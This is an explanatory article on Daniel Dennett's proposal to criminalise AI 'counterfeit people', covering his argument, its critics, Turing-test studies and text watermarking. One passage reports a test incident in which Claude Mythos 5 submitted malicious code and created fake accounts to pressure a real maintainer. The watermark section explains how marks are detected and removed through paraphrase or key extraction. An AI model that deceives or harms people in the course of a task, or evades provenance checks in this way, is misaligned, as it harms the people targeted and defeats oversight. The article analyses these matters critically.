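# Daniel Dennett's proposal to outlaw "counterfeit people" made by AI

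## What Dennett proposed and how he came to it

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay published in The Atlantic on 16 May 2023, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) called for a law against "counterfeit people", his name for AI systems that can pass for real human beings in digital settings. He argued that such systems would weaken people's trust in one another, much as forged banknotes weaken trust in money, and would thereby weaken democracy and personal freedom. He wanted governments to punish anyone who makes or circulates such systems, and he wanted AI companies to be held responsible for the damage their products do. The essay is a short opinion piece and leaves some of its central terms undefined.

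Dennett taught philosophy at Tufts University for decades and wrote books for the general public about consciousness, evolution and religion, including *Consciousness Explained* and *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. At a memorial symposium, the philosopher David Chalmers called him "a huge figure in philosophy and cognitive science" (Tufts Now, *Can AI Be Conscious?*, 2025). AI was the last subject he campaigned on. In the autumn after the essay, he told an interviewer that he was giving almost all his energy to it (Tufts Now, *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI*, 2023).

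Much of the essay depends on an idea from Dennett's earlier work, the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett's own example is a chess computer. A person playing against it cannot follow its calculations, but she can often guess its next move by supposing that it believes its queen is under threat and wants to protect it. Schwitzgebel (2025) recalls in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* that in the 1970s and 1980s Dennett held that to have beliefs and desires is just to be the kind of thing whose behaviour people can predict this way. In the 2023 essay, he presented the stance mainly as a weakness. He wrote that anything that seems to talk sensibly triggers it, and that even experts find it almost impossible to resist.

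### Where the idea came from

Dennett wanted prison for AI impersonation well before ChatGPT. *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (Maden, 2024) quotes the final chapter of Dennett's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), where he wrote that the creators of systems that deliberately hide their gaps in competence should go to jail for "creating or using an artificial intelligence that impersonates a human being". But his main worry in that chapter was that people would overrate what their machines understood and hand over decisions too early. He objected to a chatty, human-sounding voice because it hid what the program could not do, and he wanted advertisers to list a program's known shortcomings, much as drug companies list side effects.

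He returned to the subject in "What Can We Do?", a chapter in the collection *Possible Minds*. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, an adapted version published by Wired, Dennett (2019) wrote that "we're making tools, not colleagues" and that law should help to mark the difference. He called humanoid touches false advertising. He blamed part of the problem on the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal that a machine should count as thinking if its conversation can fool a human judge, because the test had given programmers the goal of creating an illusion. At this stage, he proposed holding people legally accountable for encouraging others to trust AI systems more than they should, and requiring the systems' operators to be licensed and bonded, as pharmacists and crane operators are.

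The same text comes closest to explaining what a counterfeit person lacks. Dennett once asked his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, not as a surrogate for a human owner. He thought this was difficult because such a robot has too little to lose. Locking it up barely inconveniences it, and dismantling it does not kill it if somebody has kept a copy of the software, so nothing backs its promises.

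Dennett made the proposal on 1 March 2023 in *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), a magazine profile of Emily Bender, a linguist who warns that people imagine a mind behind machine-written text. He described counterfeiting money as vandalism against society, recalled that states had once executed people for it, and said that counterfeiting people was "at least as serious". He repeated his point about stakes, saying that artificial people are amoral actors because they are "sort of immortal". He said "We want smart machines, not artificial colleagues," and asked for strict liability, meaning legal responsibility for harm without proof of negligence or bad intent, for anyone whose product was used to make counterfeit people.

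The following month, The Economist published *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari that Dennett later quoted in his own. Harari argued that democracy is a conversation and that machines able to join it unnoticed could destroy it. He said that arguing about abortion or climate change with a disguised bot is wasted effort, because the bot has no opinion to change but can keep adjusting its messages until they work on the person. He added that AI could mass-produce intimacy and use it to sell products or candidates. The first regulation he proposed was a legal duty to disclose to people that they are dealing with an AI system. He proposed no criminal penalties in that essay, but he later called for prison terms too.

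Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, described Dennett's essay as an alarmist piece that amplified Harari's concerns. That description fits the passages on democracy and disclosure but fits the rest less well, because Dennett had already called for jail terms in 2017, and had made the comparison with money and proposed strict liability some weeks before Harari's essay appeared. Schliesser also noticed how harshly Dennett wrote about AI researchers, many of whom admired him.

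By then, researchers had also built an imitation of Dennett. Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* reported that a small group made "DigiDan", with his permission, by further training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and asked the model each one four times, without selecting the better answers. Participants then saw the five answers to each question side by side and tried to identify Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

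In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) reported that 25 experts on Dennett's work correctly identified his answers 51% of the time. The researchers had expected 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs scored 48%, and ordinary participants did little better than chance. Asked whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs, DigiDan answered that some existing robots already had them, and 11 of the 25 experts took this for Dennett's answer. Only five chose his actual reply, that smart machines have no beliefs because they cannot act on them. Schwitzgebel thinks the experts were relying on the position Dennett had held for most of his career, before he became more sceptical about AI.

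These results are only partly relevant to the essay. The participants knew that four of the five answers were fake and were looking for the real one, but people don't read ordinary emails that way. They also saw only single paragraphs and could not ask follow-up questions, which would have made the real answer easier to identify. The legal scholar John Danaher has conjectured that the experiment contributed to Dennett's unease. It may have, but Dennett had called for jail three years before GPT-3 existed, so the experiment can at most have sharpened a view he already held.

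### The argument and the five demands

Dennett did not number his steps. Put in order, the case he made in The Atlantic rests on six claims:

1. People take the intentional stance towards anything that seems to talk sensibly with them, and they can hardly stop themselves.
2. AI systems trigger it so well that people will soon find it next to impossible to tell them from human beings.
3. Even while people can still expose the fakes, checking for them costs trust. Friends and relatives who have to test one another with trick questions online have already lost something.
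4. Powerful people, companies and governments will use these systems to control public attention, and through it the public.
5. The systems can copy themselves and evolve, so their makers may lose control of them.
6. Democracy needs the informed consent of the governed, which a misled or exhausted public cannot give.

The third claim has its background in his 2019 text, where he discussed the trained operators of AI systems and called the capacity to resist treating an apparent person as a person "an ugly talent, reeking of racism or species-ism". If everybody has to acquire this talent to read their messages safely, they will presumably use it on real people too, and some of those people will be suspected without cause.

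The fourth and sixth claims work together, and Dennett saw two possible bad outcomes. Counterfeit people might play on the public's fears and talk it into policies that leave it more open to manipulation than before. Or people might stop paying attention and become "passive and ignorant pawns". This second outcome could happen without anyone believing a falsehood, if sorting true from false became too much work.

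He explained the fifth claim more fully to Tufts Now in October 2023. He argued that software copies itself very accurately and changes very fast, and that copying with variation leads to evolution. Darwin saw that domestication depends on controlling reproduction. Rats and pigeons have adapted to life alongside people, but nobody controls their breeding, and Dennett thought software of that kind had already arrived. He gave little evidence for this. He said that recent experiments had shown software replicating without human help, but he did not name any, and his example was a story about GPT-4 tricking a person into solving a captcha, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, which involves deception rather than copying.

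From these claims Dennett drew five demands:

- A ban on making counterfeit people.
- A ban on passing them along, which is to say putting someone else's counterfeit person into circulation, as one might spend a forged note.
- Watermarks, patterns in AI output that software can detect and that are hard to remove. Makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that interrupts a fake message with a warning. The model was the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on many banknotes that makes some copiers refuse to copy them. Anyone caught disabling a watermark, or passing along material stripped of one, would face "horrific penalties".
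- Strict liability for AI companies, covering misuse of their products and also "of the products of their products", since Dennett expected the systems to evolve.
- Prison and restitution for individuals. Dennett opposed the death penalty for any crime, but he wanted executives and their technicians to risk life in prison and to owe billions for the harm done.

Dennett's remarks to Weil in March include the liability rule but not the watermark or the second ban. In the essay he explained how the rule would work. Insurers, who would have to pay out when a product deceived somebody, would press the companies to make deception difficult. He had also counted on insurers in 2019, when he proposed licensing the operators. Dennett admitted that the banknote system was not foolproof, but he thought it enough that beating it cost more than it was worth to almost anyone.

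### Two readings of the ban

It is less clear what the first two demands would outlaw. Splice Today's *I Am the Most Dangerous Artifact in Human History* complained that Dennett "never said what he meant by 'counterfeit person'". This is a little unfair, since he described them as people "who can pass for real in many of the new digital environments". But the word "can" leaves the scope unclear, because almost any fluent chatbot can pass for a person if someone removes its label, even though almost none does while the label is in plain view.

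On a strict reading, Dennett wanted to ban every AI system that could pass as human, labelled or not. This reading is supported by his wish for tools rather than colleagues, and by the wording of the ban, which would forbid creating these systems and not only lying about them. Two of his six claims also support it, since a company could use an openly artificial companion to steer its users' attention, and a labelled program could copy itself as easily as an unlabelled one. If experts find the intentional stance almost impossible to resist, a label might not stop people from adopting it either.

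On a narrower reading, Dennett wanted to ban only AI that hides what it is. He endorsed Harari's disclosure duty and proposed watermarks as the way to meet it. He also expected liability to make companies ensure that people can easily tell when they are talking to an AI product, which suggests that he expected such products to remain legal. He had already written in his 2017 book, in a passage that Maden quotes, that people who are dealing with a computer ought to be aware of it.

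Schmidt (2024), in *Dr. Daniel Dennett*, summarises a talk, recorded at an American air force base, in which a listener asked Dennett whether "counterfeit people" covered only attempts to pass off systems like GPT-3 as people, or any non-biological human. According to the summary, Dennett answered that no existing technology is a person and that the key was for nobody to be fooled. The summary is in note form, so its exact wording is not reliable, but it favours the narrower reading, as do the remedies in the essay. The strict reading is closer to the sentence that announces the ban, however, and a legislator who copied that sentence into a statute would probably enact the strict version.

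Four ordinary cases show how much the two readings differ. The simplest is a chatbot on a company's website under a notice saying that it is an AI system. The narrower reading allows it, but the strict reading forbids it, along with nearly every general-purpose chatbot on the market, because the same program could pass for a person elsewhere. Even under the narrower reading, the notice may not be enough, because a user can copy the chatbot's words into an email without the notice, which is presumably why Dennett wanted the mark in the output itself.

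An AI voice that answers a call centre's telephone and lets callers think it is human breaks both versions of the ban, but it is unclear who committed the offence. The firm that runs the call centre has passed along a counterfeit person. The developer may have sold the firm a product with a disclosure message, which the firm then switched off. Strict liability would make the developer liable anyway, since Dennett wanted it to cover "any misuse".

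Opinions will differ more about an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, when it sends emails in the user's name. Under the strict reading, the agent is banned if it writes well enough to pass for a person. Under the narrower reading, the answer seems to depend on how much the user does. If she reads and approves each message, the recipient is dealing with a person who takes responsibility for the words, and the program is something like the surrogate that Dennett set aside in his question about contracts. If the agent negotiates a price for a week and she reads none of the messages, the recipient has been talking to a product without knowing it. Dennett gave no rule for the many arrangements in between.

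A person might have a chatbot write a post and publish it under her own name. On the narrower reading, nobody has been counterfeited, because she exists and the account is hers, unless she invents a nurse or a war veteran as the post's author. On the strict reading, the chatbot's maker has already broken the law, and she may be passing along what it made. On either reading, the watermark would make her readers' phones show the same warning as for a fake, because a phone that looks for the pattern can't detect whether a real woman chose to post the text and fully agrees with it.

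## Objections to the argument and the replies

### Whether a successful imitation can be fake

Philosophers who knew Dennett's earlier work accused him of inconsistency. On his older view, if we can predict something's behavior well by treating it as having beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance, then it does have them. In *Dennett Deux*, Tim Sommers, a columnist for 3 Quarks Daily, asked how a system that meets this standard could be a fake. A chatbot that meets it would have real beliefs, so it is hard to say what it counterfeits.

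Others argued that the proposal contradicts Dennett's rejection of philosophical zombies, imagined beings that behave exactly like conscious people but experience nothing. Dennett thought the idea was incoherent because anything that matched a conscious person in every respect would be conscious. The blogger who wrote *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* gave Dennett's texts on zombies and on counterfeit people to Claude 2, Anthropic's language model, and got the answer that the first refuted the second. The blogger was not convinced and, after corresponding with Dennett, concluded that Dennett's position allowed for things that are conscious but not persons.

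The philosopher David Wallace made a fuller defence in the comments under *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He wrote that the intentional stance works to different degrees with different things. It works thoroughly with humans, hardly at all with thermostats, and a bit with ChatGPT, though "it gives out pretty quickly". He added that Dennett explained pain and consciousness by what happens in systems inside the brain, not just by how well the stance predicts a whole creature. On that account, two things could be about equally predictable from outside although only one of them is conscious.

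Wallace's remark about ChatGPT described the chatbots of 2023, and it becomes weaker with each new model that people can successfully treat as a rational agent for longer. Such improvements do not weaken his point about consciousness.

Danaher (2024), in *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, also rejected the charge, although he did not think much of Dennett's argument overall. He agreed that the stance still broke down with current systems, and added that having beliefs and desires is not enough to make something a person. Sentience may also be necessary, or a sense of oneself as an agent who continues through time. The answer he thought most important kept most of Dennett's alarm without relying on the word "counterfeit". Even if AI people were equivalent to human ones, powerful people could still assemble huge numbers of them to manipulate everyone else. People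 already fear armies of real humans, and AI offers its owners more control and larger numbers.

Dennett replied to Sommers that language models have no higher-order desires and therefore are not persons. Sommers accepted this and dropped the objection.

### What Dennett thought a person was

The reply draws on Dennett's 1976 essay *Conditions of Personhood*, which discusses six conditions that something must meet to be a person in the moral sense, meaning someone who has rights and whom others can hold responsible. Three of these are that it is rational, that others can ascribe mental states to it, and that they take a certain stance towards it. Dennett treated these three together as defining what he called intentional systems, a class so broad that it includes chess computers and, just barely, a potted ivy that "wants" to reach the light.

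The remaining conditions are harder to meet, and each depends on the ones before it. A person must be able to reciprocate, which means treating others as having beliefs and desires of their own. A dog that begs for supper may only have learned that begging produces food. But a bird feigns a broken wing to lure a fox from her nest because she wants the fox to believe something false, which is a second-order desire, or a desire about another creature's mental states. The next condition, language, adds a further level. Dennett followed the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a speaker who means something intends the listener to recognise what the speaker is trying to do.

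The last condition is a special kind of self-consciousness, which Dennett explained with an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. People can want to have different desires, and can want those desires to govern what they do. A smoker, for example, may want his wish to quit to overcome his craving. Frankfurt thought that animals and small children lack such desires about desires. According to Dennett, someone who acts on one treats himself like another person, by arguing with himself or offering himself bribes. He connected this with responsibility, arguing that it makes sense to blame only those who can give reasons for their actions and be talked out of them.

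The reply to Sommers is a claim about particular systems at a particular time, and it might not work against a machine that had higher-order desires. Nothing in Dennett's 1976 essay restricts personhood to humans. He wrote that a person's dignity does not depend on "having been born of woman or born at all", and he left open whether computers might one day communicate in the full sense. He also could not say that such a machine's higher-order desires were merely apparent, because he held that people are entitled to ascribe desires whenever doing so is the best way to predict what a system will do. If a future system changed its own goals after losing an argument and then stuck to the change, Dennett would have had to call it at least a candidate for personhood or find another reason to refuse.

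Dennett had another reason, his 2019 argument that a robot with a backup has too little to lose to make a binding promise. That argument would apply even to a machine with rich higher-order desires, as long as someone could copy it. It probably justifies the word "counterfeit" better than the reply that satisfied Sommers.

Dennett's 1976 essay also creates a difficulty for his ban. In it he concluded that the six conditions describe an ideal that humans only approximate, and that any "passing grade" would be arbitrary. Philosophers can accept that, but a court that may send an engineer to prison for life needs to know where the line is. Crispin Sartwell, then a philosophy professor, tried to get Dennett to draw it. He recalls in Splice Today that he asked on Twitter whether the term covered his cat, his robot vacuum cleaner, Siri or characters in video games. The questions were meant to provoke,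 but the one about Siri deserved an answer. Dennett emailed him that he was misrepresenting the argument and looked "silly and needy", but by Sartwell's account never explained what the misrepresentation was.

A ban only on systems that hide what they are would avoid much of the charge of inconsistency, which is a stronger objection to a ban on every system that could pass as human. A system that pretends to be a nurse in Leeds deceives the people it talks to whether or not it is a person of some other kind. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) similarly thinks that treating a program as intelligent is often harmless and useful, and that problems start when it leads people to trust counterfeit people.

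### The comparison with money

Dennett cited the history of counterfeiting to justify severe penalties. Schliesser, who had commented on a draft of the essay, disputed that history. He argued that fake money mainly hurt the sovereign, who paid salaries and collected taxes in the same currency and wanted to control its supply. Fakes also caused some inflation and rewarded criminals, but Schliesser thought these harms were too minor to explain the death penalty. When gold and silver coins were scarce, counterfeits could even help people trade. As power passed from monarchs to parliaments in the nineteenth century, governments stopped executing forgers and gradually reduced the other penalties.

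Britain stopped hanging people for most property crimes in the same decades, so the decline in penalties for counterfeiting may show only that legislators had become less willing to use the death penalty. Still, Schliesser's account undermines Dennett's suggestion that societies have always punished counterfeiters for damaging trust.

In the first comment under Schliesser's post, Tim Worstall distinguished two crimes that Dennett had treated as one. Some counterfeiters make coins from cheap metal, and people who discover them start to doubt every coin. Others use the right metal but make the coins outside the royal mint. Those coins are as good as the king's, but the king loses his fee for minting them. Worstall suggested that an AI that fakes being human might likewise differ from one that simply comes from "not the right people".

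Dennett's argument about trust depends on the counterfeit lacking something that a real person has. It applies to a chatbot that poses as a friend but has none of a friend's commitments. A machine that met all six of his conditions for personhood would be more like a coin with the right metal content from an unauthorised mint, and someone who dealt with it honestly would not obviously have lost anything.

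Danaher suggested that Worstall's second crime might help explain why educated people were so alarmed. Several early studies had found that generative AI helped less skilled workers more than highly skilled ones. If so, AI reduces an advantage that people with advanced degrees have had, and they may dislike it for the same reason a king disliked rival mints. Danaher included himself in this group and admitted that he was speculating about motives. He warned that the equalising effect might not last, and that the owners of the AI systems would probably gain far more than any worker. He also expected the educated elite to fight back. Most importantly, he accepted that his suggestion did not answer Dennett's fears about manipulation.

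It also doesn't match Dennett's record. In 2017, years before chatbots could help with office work, he wanted jail for people who made AI that impersonates humans. The harshest penalties he proposed in 2023 were for executives of rich companies.

Part of Dennett's comparison with counterfeit money is independent of his claims about kings. He observed that modern anti-copying technology had kept counterfeit money "merely in the nuisance category for most of us", and asked whether his readers examined every $20 bill. The computer scientist Philip Wadler (2023) reproduced this passage on his blog and, in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, called the idea "a sensible proposal" and asked whether anyone was campaigning for such a law. One can agree with Wadler and still think Dennett was wrong about why states used to execute counterfeiters.

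### Democracy and the danger of overreacting

Schliesser also rejected the premise that democracy rests on informed consent. He considered informed consent an ideal that no large society could meet and that people have used to justify taking the vote away from others. Real democracies function with poorly informed voters because parties, newspapers, interest groups and civil servants make up for some of what voters don't know. He added that powerful people have always tried to control public attention, and that writers described the problem a century ago.

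This is a good objection to the premise as Dennett worded it, but a weaker premise would serve him almost as well. Newspapers can correct voters' mistakes only if editors know who is writing for them, and an interest group can represent its members only if those members are real people. Fake people could damage these institutions even if voters were never well informed.

Schliesser also worried that fear of fakes could push people into overreacting, which could itself damage trust. A society determined never to mistake a machine for a person might end up watching everyone and lose the benefits of networks that are open and therefore somewhat vulnerable. Requiring people to prove they are human before posting would be one step in that direction. He still wanted governments to start taking expert evidence and drafting careful laws at once, and he hoped that Dennett and Harari would frighten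 enough powerful people into helping.

### Whether people can tell

Sommers dropped the charge of inconsistency but kept his objection that the harms Dennett described are older than AI and do not depend on it. Con artists invent identities, and governments have long paid people to pose as ordinary citizens. Danaher agreed that AI can threaten freedom without resembling a person. To answer them, a defender of Dennett has to show that AI systems do pass as human and that this makes deception cheaper or more effective.

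There is now good evidence that AI programs can pass as people in writing. In Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games when it had instructions to play a young person who knows internet slang. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56% of its games with the same instructions. They chose GPT-4o, which had no such character to play, in 21%, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, which announced the study's journal publication in 2026, nobody had previously found a model that judges took for human as often as actual humans in Turing's format.

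The chatbot's instructions accounted for much of the difference, and anyone can write such instructions. This supports Dennett's claim that telling people from machines would become very hard, but it also suggests that whoever sets up a chatbot to deceive contributes more to the deception than whoever built the underlying model.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, a language with much less training text. They used ChatGPT 5.2, let it write its own instructions for seeming human, and set no time limit, so games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but in the 23 rounds where they said so, they were right twice and wrong 15 times. The sample is small, and the researchers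 made the model match the length of the human's answers, which removed one possible clue. Even so, conversations much longer than those in a five-minute test did not enable the judges to identify the human reliably.

Speech was harder to fake, at least for the voice systems tested in *Human or Machine?* (2026). Listeners judged real English speakers to be human 86.7% of the time, compared with 37.8% for the best machine and 25.9% for GPT-4o. Newer systems may well do better.

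Dennett also worried that friends would have to test one another, a worry that assumes AI can imitate a particular person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested an imitation built from ten years of a co-author's private messages by letting the co-author's friends and colleagues question it. They chose the system over a human friend impersonating the co-author in 7 of 10 rounds. When the real co-author took part, they chose correctly in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from guessing. The rules limited players to set topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and discouraged questions like what someone had given a friend for a birthday, which would have made the game too easy.

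So friends probably can still catch an impostor if they ask the right question. Dennett's point was that having to ask already harms them, and none of these researchers measured that harm. Sartwell supplies at most an anecdote, which is that Dennett repeatedly speculated in public during their quarrel that Sartwell was a chatbot. Dennett presumably meant it as an insult, but nobody could easily have disproved it online.

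Judges in a Turing test also know that one of their partners is a machine, so they probe for it. Rapaport recalls that Dennett distinguished such "aggressive probing" from "friendly conversation". Most people online are having friendly conversations, so laboratory results probably understate how easily a machine can fool someone who has no reason to check.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

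An experiment on Reddit tested people who had no such warning. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-run accounts post more than 1,700 comments in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users publish an opinion and award a point to anyone who changes it. The accounts posed as, among others, a trauma counsellor and a rape survivor. For some comments, a second model first guessed the user's age, sex and politics from their old posts. The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments earned points three to six times as often as human comments, and that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote them. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

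This study is the best evidence for Harari's fear, which Dennett shared, that disguised machines could join public debate and change minds. It also partly answers Sommers's objection. A human liar could have invented the counsellor, but few would have had time to study each reader's history before replying. But the users had come to the forum asking for someone to change their minds, so the results may not apply to people who want to keep their opinions.

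Governments have tried the same thing with less obvious success. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind two propaganda campaigns, The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Iranian operators had invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. Their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention. The Russian operators had more effect, since some of their claims provoked official denials, but they relied on forged documents and a front organisation whose real staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. The case supports Dennett's claim that governments would use such tools, and it shows that fake people can get past editors. It does not show that they controlled anyone's attention, and Sommers could fairly say that propagandists have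 always invented journalists.

His objection fits a third case less well, because no human planned the deception. The UK AI Security Institute described this case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a security test that July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking. The institute found that no harm resulted. When the testers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often.

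Dennett had warned that makers might lose control of these systems, and in this incident a model produced counterfeit people that nobody had ordered. But it did not copy itself or evolve, which was how Dennett expected makers to lose control. The incident also bears on his reply to Sommers. The natural explanation of the fake accounts is that the model wanted the maintainer to believe other people were behind them. By Dennett's 1976 standard, that is a second-order desire, like the bird's. It is not yet the kind Frankfurt had in mind, because nothing in the incident suggests that the model wanted to change what it wanted.

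## Whether watermarks could expose fake people

### The pattern on banknotes

Dennett modelled his watermark on the EURion constellation, a group of five small rings that many central banks have printed on their notes since about 1996. The group is repeated across the paper at different angles. On some American bills, the rings are the zeros in tiny yellow numbers. Some colour copiers check each page for this arrangement, and a single group is enough to stop them. Central banks have never officially discussed the pattern. The security researcher Markus Kuhn found it in 2002 while experimenting with a copier that would not reproduce banknotes, and he named it after the euro and the constellation Orion.

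Dennett wanted phones and other devices to check for a mark in AI output in much the same way. Daily Nous quotes him as writing that computer scientists could make "almost indelible patterns that will scream FAKE!" if device makers cooperated.

An important flaw in the comparison is that the rings are on the genuine note, whereas Dennett's pattern would be on the fake. A forger has to start from a real note, so the copier detects the rings, and if he draws his own note without them, it looks less like money. Someone who removes Dennett's pattern is left with text that looks like any other, because people's own writing never had the pattern. If a phone finds no mark in a message, that therefore reveals very little about who wrote it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns users that text without a detectable mark may still come from an AI system.

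Dennett's plan therefore depends on how hard the mark is to remove and on how many AI systems add it.

### How to mark plain text

An image has millions of pixels in which to hide a pattern, but plain text has only its words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a way to hide a mark in the choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next. The watermark works as follows:

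1. Before the model chooses a token, a program puts the previous token through a secret formula and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The division looks random, but the same previous token always produces the same one.
3. The program adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, and the model then chooses in the usual way.
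4. A detector that has the formula later goes through the text, works out the green half at each position and counts the green tokens.

The bonus in the researchers' main example raises the odds of a green token about sevenfold. If two words fit equally well and only one is green, the model picks the green one about 88% of the time. If one word is nearly certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", the bonus hardly matters, so the text still makes sense.

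Someone who knows nothing about the lists will use green words about half the time. The detector measures how far a text departs from that. If *T* is the number of words and *G* the number of green ones, treating each word as one token, then

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

An unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green ones. If the detector counts 140, z is (140 − 100)/√50, or about 5.7. Fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts of that length would contain that many green words, so the count is strong evidence of a watermark.

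A 20-word message with the same share of green words would have 14 of them. Since 10 would be expected by chance, z is only 4/√5, or about 1.8. A phone that gave a warning at that score would wrongly flag about one in 17 messages that people had written themselves.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested requiring a z above 4, which would wrongly flag about three human texts in 100,000. If 70% of the words are green, a text needs more than 100 words to pass, and most chat messages are much shorter. A detector could combine messages, and twenty 20-word messages from the same account would give a z of 8. But by then the conversation would be well under way, and the phone would have had to store and analyse all of it.

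The method works well on longer passages. When the researchers generated about 500 news-like texts of 200 tokens each, the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the texts it missed had predictable wording, for example because the model was repeating memorised text.

AI companies now use related methods in their products. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When several words would work equally well, a model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine that number, and someone with the key can later check whether the word choices match it. Google tested SynthID-Text on part of its Gemini chatbot's traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Anthropic says the watermark is weaker in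 short passages, factual statements and code, where the model has fewer free choices.

### Rewriting, open models and secret keys

Changing a few words does not remove a watermark from a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated what would happen if someone who knew the lists changed 200 tokens in a 1,000-token text, choosing each replacement to do as much damage as possible. In the strict version of their scheme, where the model uses only green tokens, 600 green tokens would remain, and z would still be about 6.3.

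But a deceiver can rewrite the whole text instead of changing it word by word. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, and says that heavy paraphrasing or translation can make it undetectable. The weakest part of Dennett's plan is its reliance on the cost of beating the system. That cost may well deter people from copying banknotes, but rewriting a paragraph costs almost nothing, and a propaganda office that can produce a hundred articles can have them all rewritten.

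Openly released models are a separate problem. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add the watermark each time the model writes. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, whoever runs the model controls how it chooses words and can leave the watermark out. Researchers have trained models to produce a watermark without that extra step, but later users can weaken it by training the model further. A ban could punish these users if they were caught, but a phone would have no watermark to detect.

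The watermark can also flag messages from real people. A translation by Claude carries the watermark, because Claude chose every word. If a nurse had Claude translate her message to a patient's family into Tagalog, Dennett's software would interrupt it with a warning, provided the message was long enough for the watermark to be detected. A message from an invented nurse would get through if somebody had rewritten it first. Proofreading is less of a problem, since Anthropic says that a few corrections usually leave too little for the detector to find.

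Outsiders may also be unable to read an AI watermark, because each company has its own secret key, whereas copier makers can all look for the same rings on banknotes. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) used a published test to look for a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1 from the outside. The test found none in ten configurations, although Anthropic says the model has one. The same test did detect a watermark in a small model that Desyatirikov had marked locally.

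A redesigned test had Fable write a long number and then choose a word, and its choice varied by 57 percentage points depending on the number's last digit. In two sibling models that Anthropic did not yet list as marked, the variation was 7 and 12 points. Desyatirikov still called the result inconclusive under the rules set in advance, because Fable had refused 44% of the requests and refused some versions more often than others. An openly available model with no watermark also varied as much as Fable. Anthropic later marked the sibling models, and one of them then began to show a shift of the same size, which hints that the effect was real.

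Desyatirikov could send the model thousands of prompts, but a phone has only the message it is checking, so it would need either the key or access to the company's detector. If every phone held the key, somebody would eventually extract it. They could then edit AI text, checking each version until the mark disappeared, or put the mark on text that a person had written. If the phone used the company's detector instead, it would have to send people's private messages to the company. For now, Anthropic offers its text detector only in a private preview, to some businesses and to bodies such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers and researchers.

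### Pictures, recordings and live voices

Pictures and recordings have more room than text for a hidden pattern. They also usually come in files, which can carry a signed note about where they came from. The main standard for these notes is C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing software use. A screenshot or a change of format can easily strip the notes.

A watermark in the pixels survives a screenshot better, but people can damage it on purpose. In *UnMarker* (2025), Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner tested a removal method on several image watermarks. Detectors found even the most durable watermark in only 43% of the altered images. In *How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Yizhu Wen and colleagues found no audio watermark that survived every distortion they tried.

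A live telephone call is even harder to check. There is no file to carry a signed note, and the watermark has to survive background noise and the telephone network's compression. The detector also has to find it within seconds, before the caller has persuaded anyone. But the phone is already processing the sound, so it could warn its owner if the company that made the voice had watermarked it. This could help with a call centre that switches off a disclosure message, because the firm would probably not bother to remove the watermark as well. It would help much less against a criminal who runs a voice model that adds no watermark.

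### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists some exceptions, including source code and help with standard editing. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026. An amending regulation set that deadline in a new paragraph of Article 111. Anthropic's list of marked models now goes back to Claude Opus 3.

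Watermarking is the part of Dennett's plan that has come closest to becoming law, but without the warning to viewers that he proposed. An article in IP Stars points out that Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act does not expressly require a mark that people can perceive, and asks how often readers use a detection tool to check for AI origin. Other parts of Article 50 require visible labels on deepfakes and some published text, and require AI systems to disclose that they are AI.

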